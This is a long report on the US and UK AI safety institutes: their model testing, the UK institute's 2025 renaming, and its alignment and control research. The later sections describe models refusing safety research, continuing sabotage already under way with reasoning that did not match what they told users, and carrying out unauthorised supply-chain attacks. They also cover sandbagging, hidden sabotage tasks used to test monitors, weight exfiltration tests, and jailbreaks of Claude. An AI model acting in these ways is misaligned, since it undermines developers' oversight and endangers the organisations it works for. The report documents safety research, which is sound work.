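Neither model was far ahead of the models already available. The clearest advance was o1's score on the American hacking challenges, where it led by ten percentage points. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) put the standard error at about eight points, so the lead looks like weak evidence by itself. But o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, plus three in cryptography that no other model did, which is better evidence that it was more capable.

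The same model also scored differently in the two reports. On the British apprentice-level challenges, the upgraded Claude got 36% in November and 46% in December, when it served as a comparison for o1. On the American machine learning tasks, its score fell from 57% to at most 49%. The testers may have changed the tasks, the number of attempts, or the software through which the models used tools. These shifts are as large as many of the gaps between models in the table, so small gaps are weak evidence that one model is better than another.

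The US centre tested biology with multiple-choice questions about practical research. The upgraded Claude usually did worse than human experts, but beat them on questions about DNA and protein sequences when it had suitable software. For o1, the researchers also rewrote some questions so that the model had to produce an answer instead of picking one. Its scores mostly fell, which suggests that multiple-choice tests can overstate what a model knows, though many of its wrong answers were off by only one, such as 380 instead of 379. The UK institute did not publish biology results for either model.

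Both institutes regularly broke Claude's safeguards with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's protections. They did not report a similar test of o1, probably because OpenAI had given them a version without all the protections it planned for release. That version also had trouble using tools, so the testers adapted their software to help it recover from errors.

Experts from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped the US centre with its hacking tests of o1. They read records of the model's attempts and judged how realistic the challenges were. TRAINS was meant to extend this kind of cooperation.

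Both institutes gave developers their findings before release, but NIST's summaries do not mention any resulting changes by the companies. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) warned in their technical report on Claude that the results did not show whether the model was safe or ready to release. The testers had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost, so the scores may be too low. The British challenges for o1 included only two at expert level and none at the level of government hackers.

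### What the centre left unfinished

The misuse guidance was the most developed of the unfinished work. The public could comment on the second draft until 15 March 2025, nearly two months after Trump took office. NIST's list of the centre's updates still included no final version in November 2026.

Other plans were at an earlier stage. In October 2024, the centre had begun asking how people should develop and use AI models for chemistry and biology. It wanted to test Claude more thoroughly after release, and its researchers recommended laboratory studies of whether AI helps people do practical biology. TRAINS was two months old. The centre had not yet published even a draft of the guidance on accidents and misalignment that MIRI had asked for.

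Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which ended the mandate for much of this work. The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were voluntary, so the revocation did not end them. NIST could probably still have finished the misuse guidance, because the first draft also cited the National AI Initiative Act, which remained in force.

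## What did the UK renaming of February 2025 change in the research?

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 intended to write the institute into law. By February 2025 it had not done so, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, needed only a speech and a press release to rename the institute and tell it what not to study.

### Labour's promise of a law

Before the election, Labour promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models, according to The Independent. Kyle, then in opposition, told BBC News that Labour would impose a "statutory code" requiring AI companies to share safety test data with the government and the institute (UKTN, 2024).

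In the King's Speech on 17 July, the new government stated an aim to regulate AI but did not propose a specific law, according to Reuters' *Britain's new government aims to regulate most powerful AI models* (2024). Nine days later, however, Kyle said in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024), that legislation would put the institute on a "statutory footing", with "a permanent remit to enhance the safety of AI over the longer term". He said a consultation would follow "shortly".

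Tech Monitor reported in November that the planned bill would turn the companies' voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute an arm's-length body, which the government funds but no department runs. *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law* (Hersey, 2024) reports that Kyle told MPs in December that developers would not face stricter conditions than they had already accepted. The change would still have been large for the researchers. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* explains that companies would have had to hand over their models for testing. A later minister would probably also have found the institute's remit harder to alter.

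In mid-January 2025 the government was still promising the institute a "permanent footing", in an answer published by the UK Parliament (2025). In *No hard proposals' UK bill was delayed by Trump re-election*, Courea (2025) cited three unnamed Labour sources and reported that ministers had hoped to publish the bill before Christmas. By late February, according to the same report, they did not expect to publish it before the summer because they wanted to align with Donald Trump's administration.

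Ministers' answers then became vaguer. Feryal Clark, a junior technology minister, told MPs in March that a consultation would come "in due course" (Clark (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*). When an MP asked in July whether the institute would get statutory powers, Clark replied that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems, and did not mention powers for the institute (Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*). That month, according to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was still preparing the consultation.

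Neither the bill nor the powers had arrived by December 2026. Andy Burnham offered four principles for AI, including human control and independent verification, but did not commit to legislating (Khan, 2026, *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI*). A few days later, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

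### The announcement of 14 February 2025

Kyle announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. According to the main source, the UK government press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the name was meant to reflect the institute's focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". The examples given were chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

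The only new unit was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the department responsible for policing. The team would study a range of crimes, including the use of AI to make sexual images of children. Earlier that month, the government had said it would make it illegal to own AI tools optimised for this purpose.

The institute would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cybersecurity, would contribute its expertise. These partnerships extended older ones, since security officials had advised the taskforce in 2023.

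In its most disputed sentence, the press release stated that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah of the Commons science committee that the department would deal with those subjects elsewhere. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of ways to reduce bias, and the department's work on AI assurance, which helps organisations adopt AI responsibly.

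On the same day, Kyle (2025) put the point more mildly in *AI Security Institute*, a written statement to Parliament. He said that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" freedom of speech or on deciding what counts as bias, and that the new name reflected priorities its staff had "always focussed on". Kyle described the limit as existing practice, whereas the press release had set it for the future.

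The letter contained two points that the press release had left out. Kyle had instructed the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The institute already considered both open and closed models eligible for testing a year earlier, so the new part was the emphasis on where a model was made. Kyle told Parliament that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously", but that models from other countries needed scrutiny too.

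Kyle also raised loss of control. He cited the international report chaired by Yoshua Bengio and warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. Someone who read only the press release could reasonably have thought that the government had lost interest in loss of control.

### The claims and the objections

In one sentence of the press release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change" and promised a "renewed focus". Ian Hogarth, who still chaired the institute, said it had focused on security "from the start".

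Critics outside government disagreed. Say's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reports that Michael Birtwistle, an associate director at the Ada Lovelace Institute, feared the AI Security Institute would now work on "a far narrower set of concerns and risks". Birtwistle welcomed fast action on crime, but objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope without a clear plan for who would study it. Birtwistle also said that AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment needed attention.

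In his letter, Kyle answered only part of this. He named two programmes that deal with bias, but he did not say that either would test frontier models before release, which was the institute's particular advantage.

Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact called the change a "downgrade of ethical considerations", according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*.

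The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, objected mainly over the quality and independence of the testing. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, took the defence partnership as a sign that Britain was considering frontier AI for military use. Khlaaf argued that these models have security flaws of their own and that an adversary may be able to extract sensitive data from them. Khlaaf welcomed the idea that the UK institute might investigate such risks, but warned that superficial tests "under the banner of security" could clear the systems before they were ready. Khlaaf also wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

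The press release gave some grounds for that worry. In it the government also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore the use of AI in public services. The Sovereign AI unit, which is separate from the institute, made the agreement, but ministers were now seeking a partnership with Anthropic while the institute's scientists looked for faults in its models.

Meyer (2025) made the boldest claim about the research, writing in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* that the institute was "no longer keeping an eye on societal risks" and no longer appeared to be focusing on AI running out of control. Ayesha Bhatti of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, made the opposite complaint in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, writing that the institute was "doubling down" on a focus that had always been narrow.

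### The work before and after

*Our Research Agenda*, which the AI Security Institute published on 6 May 2025, gave a fuller account of the institute's work. It divided the research areas into risks and solutions. Six of the areas cover particular risks, two cover measurement in general, and three cover ways to reduce risk. The table compares these areas with the subjects of the institute's publications from November 2023 to the end of 2024.

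| Area in May 2025 | Earlier equivalent | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Cyberattacks, from 2023 | Kept |
| Dual-use science | Chemistry and biology, from 2023 | Kept under a broader name |
| Criminal misuse | A topic within the work on society by October 2024 | Given its own team |
| Autonomous systems | Deception, self-replication, building better AI | Kept and extended |
| Human influence | AI's effects on minds and beliefs | Kept and renamed |
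| Societal resilience | Programme announced in May 2024, grants opened that October | Made an in-house research area |
| Science of evaluations | Development of testing methods | Named separately |
| Capabilities post-training | Getting the best performance from models under test | Named separately |
| Safeguards | Attacks on models' protections | Kept, with more work on improving them |
| Control | Safety cases about loss of control, from August 2024 | Named separately |
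| Alignment | Some work on safety cases | Named separately |
| None | Bias and discrimination, in November 2023 | Already missing by February 2024 |

Bias is the only research subject that clearly disappeared. The institute had already dropped it under the Conservatives, and Kyle's sentence confirmed that choice. His sentence may still have had an effect, because researchers who wanted to return to bias would now have had to argue against a public instruction. No earlier list of the institute's research included freedom of speech, although the institute's interest in disinformation was closely related.

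The institute kept its research on how AI affects society, contrary to Meyer's report. Its agenda includes persuasion and manipulation, excessive reliance on AI, the mass spread of AI-generated content, and economic instability caused by changes in the labour market. Of Birtwistle's three examples, the agenda covers jobs but not inequality or the environment, though the institute described its lists of future topics as samples.

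Loss of control made up a larger share of the agenda than of any earlier list. The autonomy team had built 50 tasks to test whether a model could copy itself across the internet. In one, the model has to smuggle out a copy of another model's parameters while doing a legitimate job, without a second model noticing. The team planned to measure how inclined models are to act against their users' wishes, as well as what they can do. It was particularly worried about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test to hide an ability.

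The control team built imitations of the software and infrastructure that leading developers use. Researchers gave a model a legitimate task and a secret harmful one, such as sabotaging safety research, and checked whether the monitoring caught it. The alignment team hoped to find ways to keep systems honest even when they became more capable than people. All of these programmes study risks that can arise without a human attacker.

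The timing also makes it unlikely that the renaming caused much of this expansion. The institute published its work on control measures in April 2025 and its self-replication tests at about the same time. Researchers could hardly have designed, run and written up all of that in the two months after the renaming was announced in Munich.

### The criminal misuse team

Ministers changed the organisation most visibly in its work on crime. Criminal misuse was one item among several in autumn 2024, but by May 2025 it had a team, a partner department and a research plan.

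The team started with threat models, which describe how a particular kind of criminal might use AI. It wrote these with the Home Office, police and national security officials, and looked for crimes where a frontier model would help more than searching the ordinary internet or the dark web.

The researchers then wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as embezzling from a company without the auditors noticing. Some requests were openly harmful, while others could have had an innocent purpose. The researchers reworded and repeated them to make a large set, which they put to a range of models. Another model graded each reply as a refusal, an insubstantial answer or a substantial one. The researchers gave the results to developers, who could use them to train their models to refuse more reliably.

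A test like this shows whether a model will try to help, but not whether its advice would work. AI Security Institute staff acknowledged this limit, and also that the tests used only text and that each consisted of a single question and answer. They planned to set longer tasks, grade the outputs against criteria written by subject experts, and compare the help models gave with what people could do using internet search. They also planned tests of generated voices, images and video, which a fraudster could use to impersonate someone.

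Published work on child sexual abuse material came more slowly than the announcement implied. In February, Kyle presented the subject as one of the new team's areas of focus. In May, UK AISI called it an "emerging area" it was exploring, separate from its six main risks, and it did not publish an account of its approach until December. Legal restrictions on handling such images may have slowed the work, and some of it may have been confidential.

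### How the institute chose its priorities

In 2024 the institute had asked whether a risk was significant and plausible, and whether its staff or partners could already study it. The agenda gives a different set of considerations:

- whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security
- whether the most advanced AI makes it particularly worse
- whether a government-backed organisation is the best one to work on the solution.

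Research on bias would have been unlikely to qualify even without Kyle's sentence. Much less advanced systems also produce biased results, and universities and charities can study many of these cases without help from the security services. The same considerations favour research on hacking and weapons, where the institute has official partners that other researchers lack. They also allow work on alignment and societal resilience, because severe harm counts whether or not it threatens national security.

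The institute acknowledged in its agenda that it had changed its programme in response to "government and international priorities" as well as advances in AI, and that it might add topics for the same reasons. It did not say how much weight it gave those priorities relative to its scientists' own judgement.

The institute also wanted to do research that governments and developers would use. It planned to brief officials in Britain, the United States and other countries, turn findings into international standards, and help developers fix the problems it found. These plans give its scientists a reason to prefer questions that a government or company is ready to act on.

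This approach probably helps explain the extra attention to measurement. One team specialised in getting the best possible performance out of models, through better tools, instructions and further training, so that the institute would not underestimate them. By May 2025 the team's agent had the best published result on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges. Another team checked the institute's statistics and looked for ways to draw conclusions from small numbers of expensive tests.

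Safeguards research had also become more practical. The institute's AgentHarm benchmark, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents, had shown that leading models would carry out many malicious requests without a jailbreak. The safeguards team now planned to help improve defences as well as attack them. For example, it was looking for ways to remove a dangerous ability from an open-weight model so that users could not easily restore it.

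### What the institute withheld

The institute said it could not publish all its methods and research objectives because of the "sensitivity of our work". It described ten of its eleven areas but left out the details of dual-use science, which includes work relevant to chemical and biological weapons.

That omission limits any judgement about the renaming. In his letter to Onwurah, Kyle had named dual-use science as the subject on which the institute works with the defence laboratory. If closer ties with the military changed the research, the change would most likely be in that area, which outsiders cannot see. The published agenda could look balanced while a growing share of staff worked on biology, or the team may have stayed as it was.

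The institute also did not say how many people or how much money each area received. The agenda is good evidence that work on alignment and societal resilience continued after the renaming, but it gives almost no indication of how large either programme was.

### Counting the blog posts

The institute's blog posts are a rough substitute for the missing staff numbers. The table groups the posts UK AISI listed for the twelve months before and the twelve months after the announcement, each under its main subject.

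| Subject | 14 February 2024 to 13 February 2025 | 14 February 2025 to 13 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation methods and results | 10 | 9 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 5 |
| Crime | 0 | 2 |
| Safety cases | 3 | 0 |
| Control and loss of control | 0 | 8 |
| Effects on society | 2 | 5 |
| The organisation and its partners | 7 | 4 |
| **Total** | **23** | **33** |

By this count, both the number and the share of the institute's publications about society rose after it dropped "safety" from its name. Work on control and loss of control grew most. Less than a month after Kyle's speech, the institute published a post about technical solutions to misuse and loss of control.

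The categories exaggerate that growth. When the institute announced its work on safety cases in August 2024, it said it would focus on loss of control and autonomy, so some of the earlier posts could go in the same row as the later ones. A few posts have no date on the list, so their place in the table is inferred from the posts around them.

Counting posts is also a poor way to measure effort. A large experiment with thousands of participants counts the same as a note about a conference, and research published in one year may have begun the year before. Secrecy distorts the count even more, making it look as if the institute gave up hacking research after the renaming. The institute had more than 80 automated hacking tests by May 2025, but in the twelve months after the renaming it published no post mainly about how well models could hack or help with biological weapons. It began to publish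 regularly about hacking in 2026.

### Why the government changed the name

Hogarth was partly right to explain the new name as a better description of work the institute was already doing. The institute had tested models for hacking and weapons knowledge from the beginning. Bhatti's complaint is useful support for this because Bhatti disliked the institute's focus and had no reason to defend its consistency.

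Kyle used "security" for the misuse of AI, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had counted under "safety" in 2023, so the new name is not obviously clearer. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) points out that in English, "security" usually implies an adversary, while "safety" also covers accidents and faulty machines. By that distinction, the new name fits the criminal misuse team well but the alignment team badly.

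The government's aim of economic growth explains much of how it presented the renaming. It had just published a plan to expand the use of AI, and Kyle described the renaming as a way of "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". But Michelle Donelan had also linked safety to the adoption of AI when she announced the original taskforce in 2023, so the growth aim does little to explain why the name changed in that particular week.

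The timing of the renaming suggests US influence. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign a declaration at the AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance said he had not come to talk about AI safety. Meyer saw the institute's new mission as part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. The British government gave other reasons for refusing to sign. According to The Independent, it said the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address harder security questions.

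Nobody has published evidence that American officials asked for the new name, and the US institute kept "safety" in its name until June 2025. A wish to please Washington could still explain why Kyle publicly ruled out work on bias and free speech, even though the UK institute was doing little or none. It explains the research less well, because criminal misuse was on the institute's list before Trump won the November 2024 election, bias had been removed nine months before the election, and Kyle made a point of defending research on loss of control.

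Kyle's own preferences may also have mattered. Later in 2025 he told the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, to concentrate on defence, according to Times Higher Education's *UK's AI powerhouse hopes undermined by Turing pivot, say critics*. The Turing had also worked on health and the environment, so the instruction threatened established research. The AI Security Institute already spent much of its time on subjects Kyle favoured, so its scientists could accept the new name without giving up their main programmes.

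## Why did the UK institute add alignment research to its testing?

The institute's tests could show that a model was not yet capable of a particular kind of harm, but not that a more capable model would be safe. When its researchers tried to write down what it would take to show the latter, they found that much of the necessary science did not exist. In 2025 the institute said it would do and fund more of that research.

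### Writing out the argument for safety

In *Why I joined AISI* (2024), Irving recalls asking what he would work on if the institute already had evaluations covered. Someone asked for his ideas, and he wrote a long list of topics on a whiteboard. He started in April 2024, and by October he was spending most of his time on safety cases for loss of control.

AISI had announced that work in August, taking its definition of a safety case from a Ministry of Defence standard. It later explained to developers that a safety case needs a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument connecting the two.

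For the models of 2024, a developer could make the fairly simple argument that its model was unable to do something harmful, and point to tests the model had failed. AISI published a template for this "inability" argument in November 2024, using hacking as the example. The argument stops working when a model starts to pass the tests. The developer then has to show that a model capable of serious harm will not cause it, or that other measures would prevent it.

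Nobody could yet write a full safety case of that sort, so the institute's researchers wrote "sketches", in which they guessed at the details and assumed the results of experiments that nobody had run. Each assumption showed where research was missing. Two of the open questions were whether a sufficiently capable model would try to get round its safety training, and whether people could supervise a model more capable than themselves. Researchers disagreed widely about both, and the institute treated the disagreement as a reason to start early. It worked on sketches with two leading AI companies and with outside groups that included Apollo Research and the Centre for the Governance of AI.

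*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticizes how alignment researchers use safety cases. It says they tend to write one to justify a system that already exists, whereas safety engineers use one throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. This criticism is serious for a company that plans to rely on a safety case when it releases a model, but it matters less for the institute's sketches, which were mainly a way of finding research questions.

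### The March 2025 statement

The institute explained its new direction on 11 March 2025 in *How we’re addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations*. It argued that AI systems were improving faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and that the gap was "growing fast". The institute had spent the previous year building tests. It would now put more effort into reducing the risks those tests measured, by doing its own research and funding other people's.

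The institute gave no measurement of the gap. Irving had made the argument more specifically the previous October, saying that every existing approach to safety still had major unsolved conceptual or experimental problems, and that researchers had known about many of these problems for years.

AISI divided its work between misuse, in which a person uses a model to do harm or tampers with it, and loss of control, in which the model acts against its developers' intentions. Loss of control needs different remedies because safeguards against misuse are not designed to withstand a model that is trying to subvert them. The institute also studies control methods, but it expected them to become unreliable above a certain level of capability, so it wanted alignment methods ready for systems beyond that level.

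There was no formal list of criteria for choosing problems, but the choices have two things in common. The institute looked for places where existing protections would fail. With open-weight models, for example, most safeguards stop working once the developer has published the parameters. The institute also wanted to map the problems systematically, so that universities and companies could share them out. In alignment it picked three:

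- rewarding the right behaviour when people cannot judge the answer
- making sure that a model's remaining errors don't add up to a harmful pattern
- getting AI assistants to do their best when they help people supervise other AI systems.

The institute reorganised its teams as its research changed. Irving's *Reflections on AISI* (2026), written as he prepared to leave, describes how he set up a safety case team soon after he arrived and later split it into several. The institute can test developers' defences against risks that already exist, such as people using models to help make biological weapons, by trying to break them. But experts disagree about how plausible loss of control is, and no developer had defences against it to test when the institute began its work.

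### What Irving thought a government could add

Irving gave two reasons in 2024 for leaving Google DeepMind for the government. He thought safety research was progressing too slowly and that competition constantly pressured companies to choose speed over caution. He told TIME that even companies that wanted to put safety first would find it hard. He also thought very few senior researchers were doing technical work close to policy, so one more would make a larger difference there than in a company. All but one of the people he asked for advice agreed.

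These are stronger reasons for a government to employ alignment researchers as advisers than to do alignment research itself. Irving did not originally expect to do much of that research. He later wrote that he had thought of the move as "setting aside technical safety research", because he believed most of the work he cared about needed a company's models and computing power. By 2026 he considered this a mistake.

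In an August 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast about AI, Irving said the institute had three advantages over companies. It could work with national security officials, who hold information needed to judge some of the risks; it was close to policymakers; and other governments would listen to it. He said that research by non-profits such as METR and Apollo was better received abroad when the institute presented it alongside its own.

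### Dividing the problem among specialists

The alignment team set out its method in May 2025, a day after the institute published its general research agenda. The institute started from the view that no known technical method would reliably prevent loss of control once AI passed human-level general ability. The team would take a promising proposal for aligning such a system, sketch the safety case a developer would need before relying on it, and look for gaps in that case.

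The team expected that many of the holes could be restated as problems in established fields such as complexity theory, which studies how much computation a problem needs. A complexity theorist could then work on one without first learning the whole of alignment. The team estimated that the existing problems could occupy ten times as many theorists as were then working on alignment. It planned to find specialists who were not yet working on alignment and pay them to try. The institute has since created a fund for outside research, the Alignment Project.

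The team began with honesty in AI systems. Researchers could ask an honest system whether a plan was dangerous, and the team thought many routes from misalignment to large-scale harm involved deception. Honesty is also easier to define than good behaviour in general, and researchers can sometimes check it.

The team also wanted what it called asymptotic guarantees. These are proofs that a training method will produce the desired behaviour if it has enough resources, such as training time and good human judgements. Experiments on today's models might not predict the behaviour of much more capable ones, and the team thought a complete mathematical proof of safety was probably out of reach. An asymptotic guarantee is a compromise between experiments and a complete proof, and it still needs evidence that real training comes close to the conditions it assumes.

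### A worked example: debate

Developers train models partly by having people rate their answers. This works badly if the raters can't tell a good answer from a bad one. In 2018 Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, proposed making two AI systems debate the answer in front of a human judge. Each system tries to expose flaws in what the other says, and training rewards the winner. The debaters narrow the dispute to a point simple enough for a person to judge. If honesty is the best way to win, training should make the systems honest.

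Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what a developer would have to show before relying on this. They imagined an AI company using a slightly superhuman agent to do research, and asked how the company could know that the agent was not sabotaging the work, for example by reporting false results. The company would have to defend four claims:

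1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as it can be played.
2. An agent that plays this well gives wrong answers in no more than a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low while the company uses the agent, because training continues.
4. The agent cannot do unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The last claim depends on how many bad actions effective sabotage would need. If the agent takes 2,000 actions during a job and one in a thousand is bad, about two will be bad, so the company is safe only if sabotage would need many more than two. Buhl and colleagues call such a setting "low-stakes", meaning that the greatest loss from any one decision, multiplied by the delay before the next round of training, is small compared with everything at stake. The argument would not cover an agent that could cause a disaster with a single action.

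Each claim leads to research problems for different specialists. One problem for the claim about wrong answers is "obfuscated arguments". In experiments with human debaters at OpenAI, dishonest players could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. Buhl and colleagues hoped to avoid this with new rules, under which one player breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The rules work well only if small changes in those estimates don't change the final answer. Theorists and experimenters would need to find out whether that holds for real questions.

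The claim about training fails if an agent avoids some good strategies so that training never reinforces them. Buhl and colleagues admit that "we know very little" about how serious this is or how to prevent it. They think researchers will probably need new ways to examine a model's internal workings. Human judges are another weak point because they may be consistently wrong about certain subjects. The team wanted cognitive scientists to study when this happens.

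Standard learning theory treats the remaining errors as random, but a capable misaligned system might be able to choose when to make them, and two deliberate errors could do much more damage than two accidental ones.

Buhl and colleagues concluded that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". In experiments, debate had helped judges when the debaters had information that the judges lacked, but researchers had not reproduced the benefit when the debaters had no such information. More than a year later, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there was still no good solution to obfuscated arguments, and that current models became less accurate after only a few turns of debate.

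The sketch may be useful even if debate never works. One reader of the team's agenda expected debate to fail but thought many of the smaller problems would be worth solving anyway. The team agreed that some of its results needed to be independent of debate. This is probably the best argument for the team's method, since it means the research doesn't depend entirely on one uncertain idea.

### Testing Claude for sabotage

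While the alignment team worked on methods for future systems, other researchers at the institute looked for misalignment in existing ones. By March 2026 they had an Alignment Red Team, according to AISI's job notice *(Alignment) Research Engineer/Research Scientist*.

The researchers published their first results in November 2025, in AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment*. They tested three of Anthropic's models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early, pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5. Each model played a research assistant inside an AI company. The researchers gave it safety work, such as changing how independently a future model could act, and checked whether it tried to undermine the work.

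They found no sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to do some of the safety research. Their stated reasons were concerns about the direction of the research, their involvement in their own training, or how far the changes went. Open refusal is much less dangerous than secret sabotage, but it would still be a nuisance to a company that wanted help with safety.

A model may behave better if it knows that it is being tested, so the researchers tried to make the simulation realistic. They ran it on descriptions of real coding tasks that the institute's staff had given Claude. The models could not reliably tell records of these simulated runs from records of the real work. But they could still pick out the alignment tests when asked, because the tasks in those tests were unusual.

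In April 2026 the institute reported a larger study, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. It tested early versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, along with Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in 297 scenarios. The scenarios varied in the purpose and method of the research and in whether it threatened the tested model's continued operation. The model did each task without human help. Another AI model then searched the record for sabotage, and people reviewed its findings.

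Again, no model started to sabotage the research unprompted. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused the work, so the earlier problem had largely gone away.

The researchers added a test in which the model took over partway through a task that an earlier agent had apparently begun to sabotage. A good assistant would point out the problem and correct it.

| Model | Started sabotage unprompted | Continued sabotage already under way |
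|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 0% |

In 65% of the cases where Mythos Preview continued the sabotage, its written reasoning did not match what it told the user, compared with 5 to 8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. AISI did not know why.

The continuation test is artificial, because a model may never be given a half-finished act of sabotage in real use. But this could happen in a company where several models share the work. A model that continues sabotage might also be more likely to start it in untested situations, though the researchers were unsure about this. The zeros in the middle column are only mildly reassuring, since all four models could tell the tests from real use when asked.

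Later results were worse, although they concerned different behaviour. In September 2026 the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had. These attacks reach a target by tampering with software or services it relies on. The institute also disclosed that agents in one of its own hacking tests had acted against real people and organisations. In October it published a study of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack in that incident.

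### Objections to doing this in government

AI companies already employ many alignment researchers, and they have the newest models and far more computing power. Irving accepts that some research is easiest inside a company, including work that needs very large training runs or full access to a leading model's internals. But he thinks company researchers come to see this as the only research that matters, and so pursue too few ideas. In particular, he told 80,000 Hours that they do hardly any theory. A researcher would therefore add more by joining a government or a non-profit than by joining a large company team.

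At least one company agrees that outside work is needed. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project and said that no single organisation could ensure that advanced AI was safe. The grant is evidence against the view that companies are already doing enough alignment research themselves, though it doesn't prove that the institute chose the right problems.

The team's small size is a harder problem. The alignment team planned to compensate by giving problems to other people, and AISI says team members also advise the researchers who receive grants. That plan still depends on a few experts who can divide up the problems well, and several of them left in 2026. Irving, Jacob Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts helped found Resolution, a California non-profit that works on aligning superintelligent AI, and other researchers from the team joined them. Irving said he was moving for family reasons.

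Resolution has since received a $160 million grant, more than the institute's entire annual funding, and it pays well above the usual rates for non-profits and universities. One reason the founders gave for staying outside AI companies was the freedom to be "loud" if they found that alignment was very hard, a freedom that civil servants would not quite have. Their departure may be no loss to the field as a whole, since they are continuing the work with more money. But the institute has lost experience that will be hard to replace because, according to Irving, it finds talented junior researchers much more easily than senior ones.

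Ministers probably get very little in the short term from a theorem about debate. The tests of Claude are more immediately useful, because the government learns from them how models behave when companies use them to build other models. Ministers made a broader case for alignment research when they launched the Alignment Project in 2025. The government said that alignment would remove "one of the largest barriers to AI adoption", and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that the project would help protect the public, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

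### How the work fitted a security institute

Kyle had defended research on loss of control when he renamed the institute, so its scientists did not have to justify it again. They also described the work in terms that suited the new name. In March 2025 the institute called both misuse and loss of control "security risks", and in its May agenda it listed autonomous systems alongside cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime.

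The change affected the institute's work as well as its label. A model that secretly works against the company using it resembles a disloyal employee, a problem security services have long dealt with. In early 2026 AISI began recruiting a team to study how AI agents could cause harm, including through loss of control. The team was to draw on the national security community's knowledge and look for measures that the British government could put in place itself.

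The work also continued under a new director. Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer at GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as interim head in 2025. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* described the appointment as a sign that the institute would concentrate on national security. The institute published much more about hacking in the following year, but it also expanded its tests for sabotage and kept recruiting people to look for misalignment.

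## What became of the UK work on AI's effects on society?

The UK institute kept its work on AI's effects on society after it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and by May 2025 it had two teams in place of a single workstream. The new name had put this part of the portfolio at most risk, because the institute's scientists could describe AI's effects on how people vote, work and form attachments as a security problem less easily than they could alignment.

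### From one workstream to two teams

Chris Summerfield joined AISI in early 2024 to lead its "societal impacts" work, which was largely about individual users. In November 2024 AISI still listed "impacts on society" among its main sets of tests, alongside hacking, weapons, agents and safeguards.

Much of this work passed to a team called Human Influence. In its May 2025 agenda, the AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the team three risks to study: deliberate persuasion and deception, one-sided emotional bonds with AI systems, and influence too subtle for users to notice. The team also surveys public attitudes. In one survey of more than a thousand people, most British respondents agreed that AI should avoid expressing emotions and disclose that it isn't human. AISI now also files an older study of human-like AI, from September 2024, under Human Influence.

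The second team, Societal Resilience, focuses on sectors where people may encounter AI without being able to control or consent to it. The institute called this work a new activity for 2025, but it had announced a programme on the subject in May 2024. Its website also mentioned "societal resilience research" in February 2025, when the newest post there dated from four days before Peter Kyle announced the institute's new name, the AI Security Institute.

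Neither team took on bias, which Kyle had left to other DSIT programmes.

### How the resilience team chooses its subjects

The resilience team explained its choices in the AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, published in July 2025. The team argued that the greatest risks from a new technology usually come from how people deploy it, and that governments lacked reliable data on this. It wanted to find out who was using frontier AI and for what, which people and systems were most vulnerable, how the risks changed as AI spread, and which remedies worked in practice.

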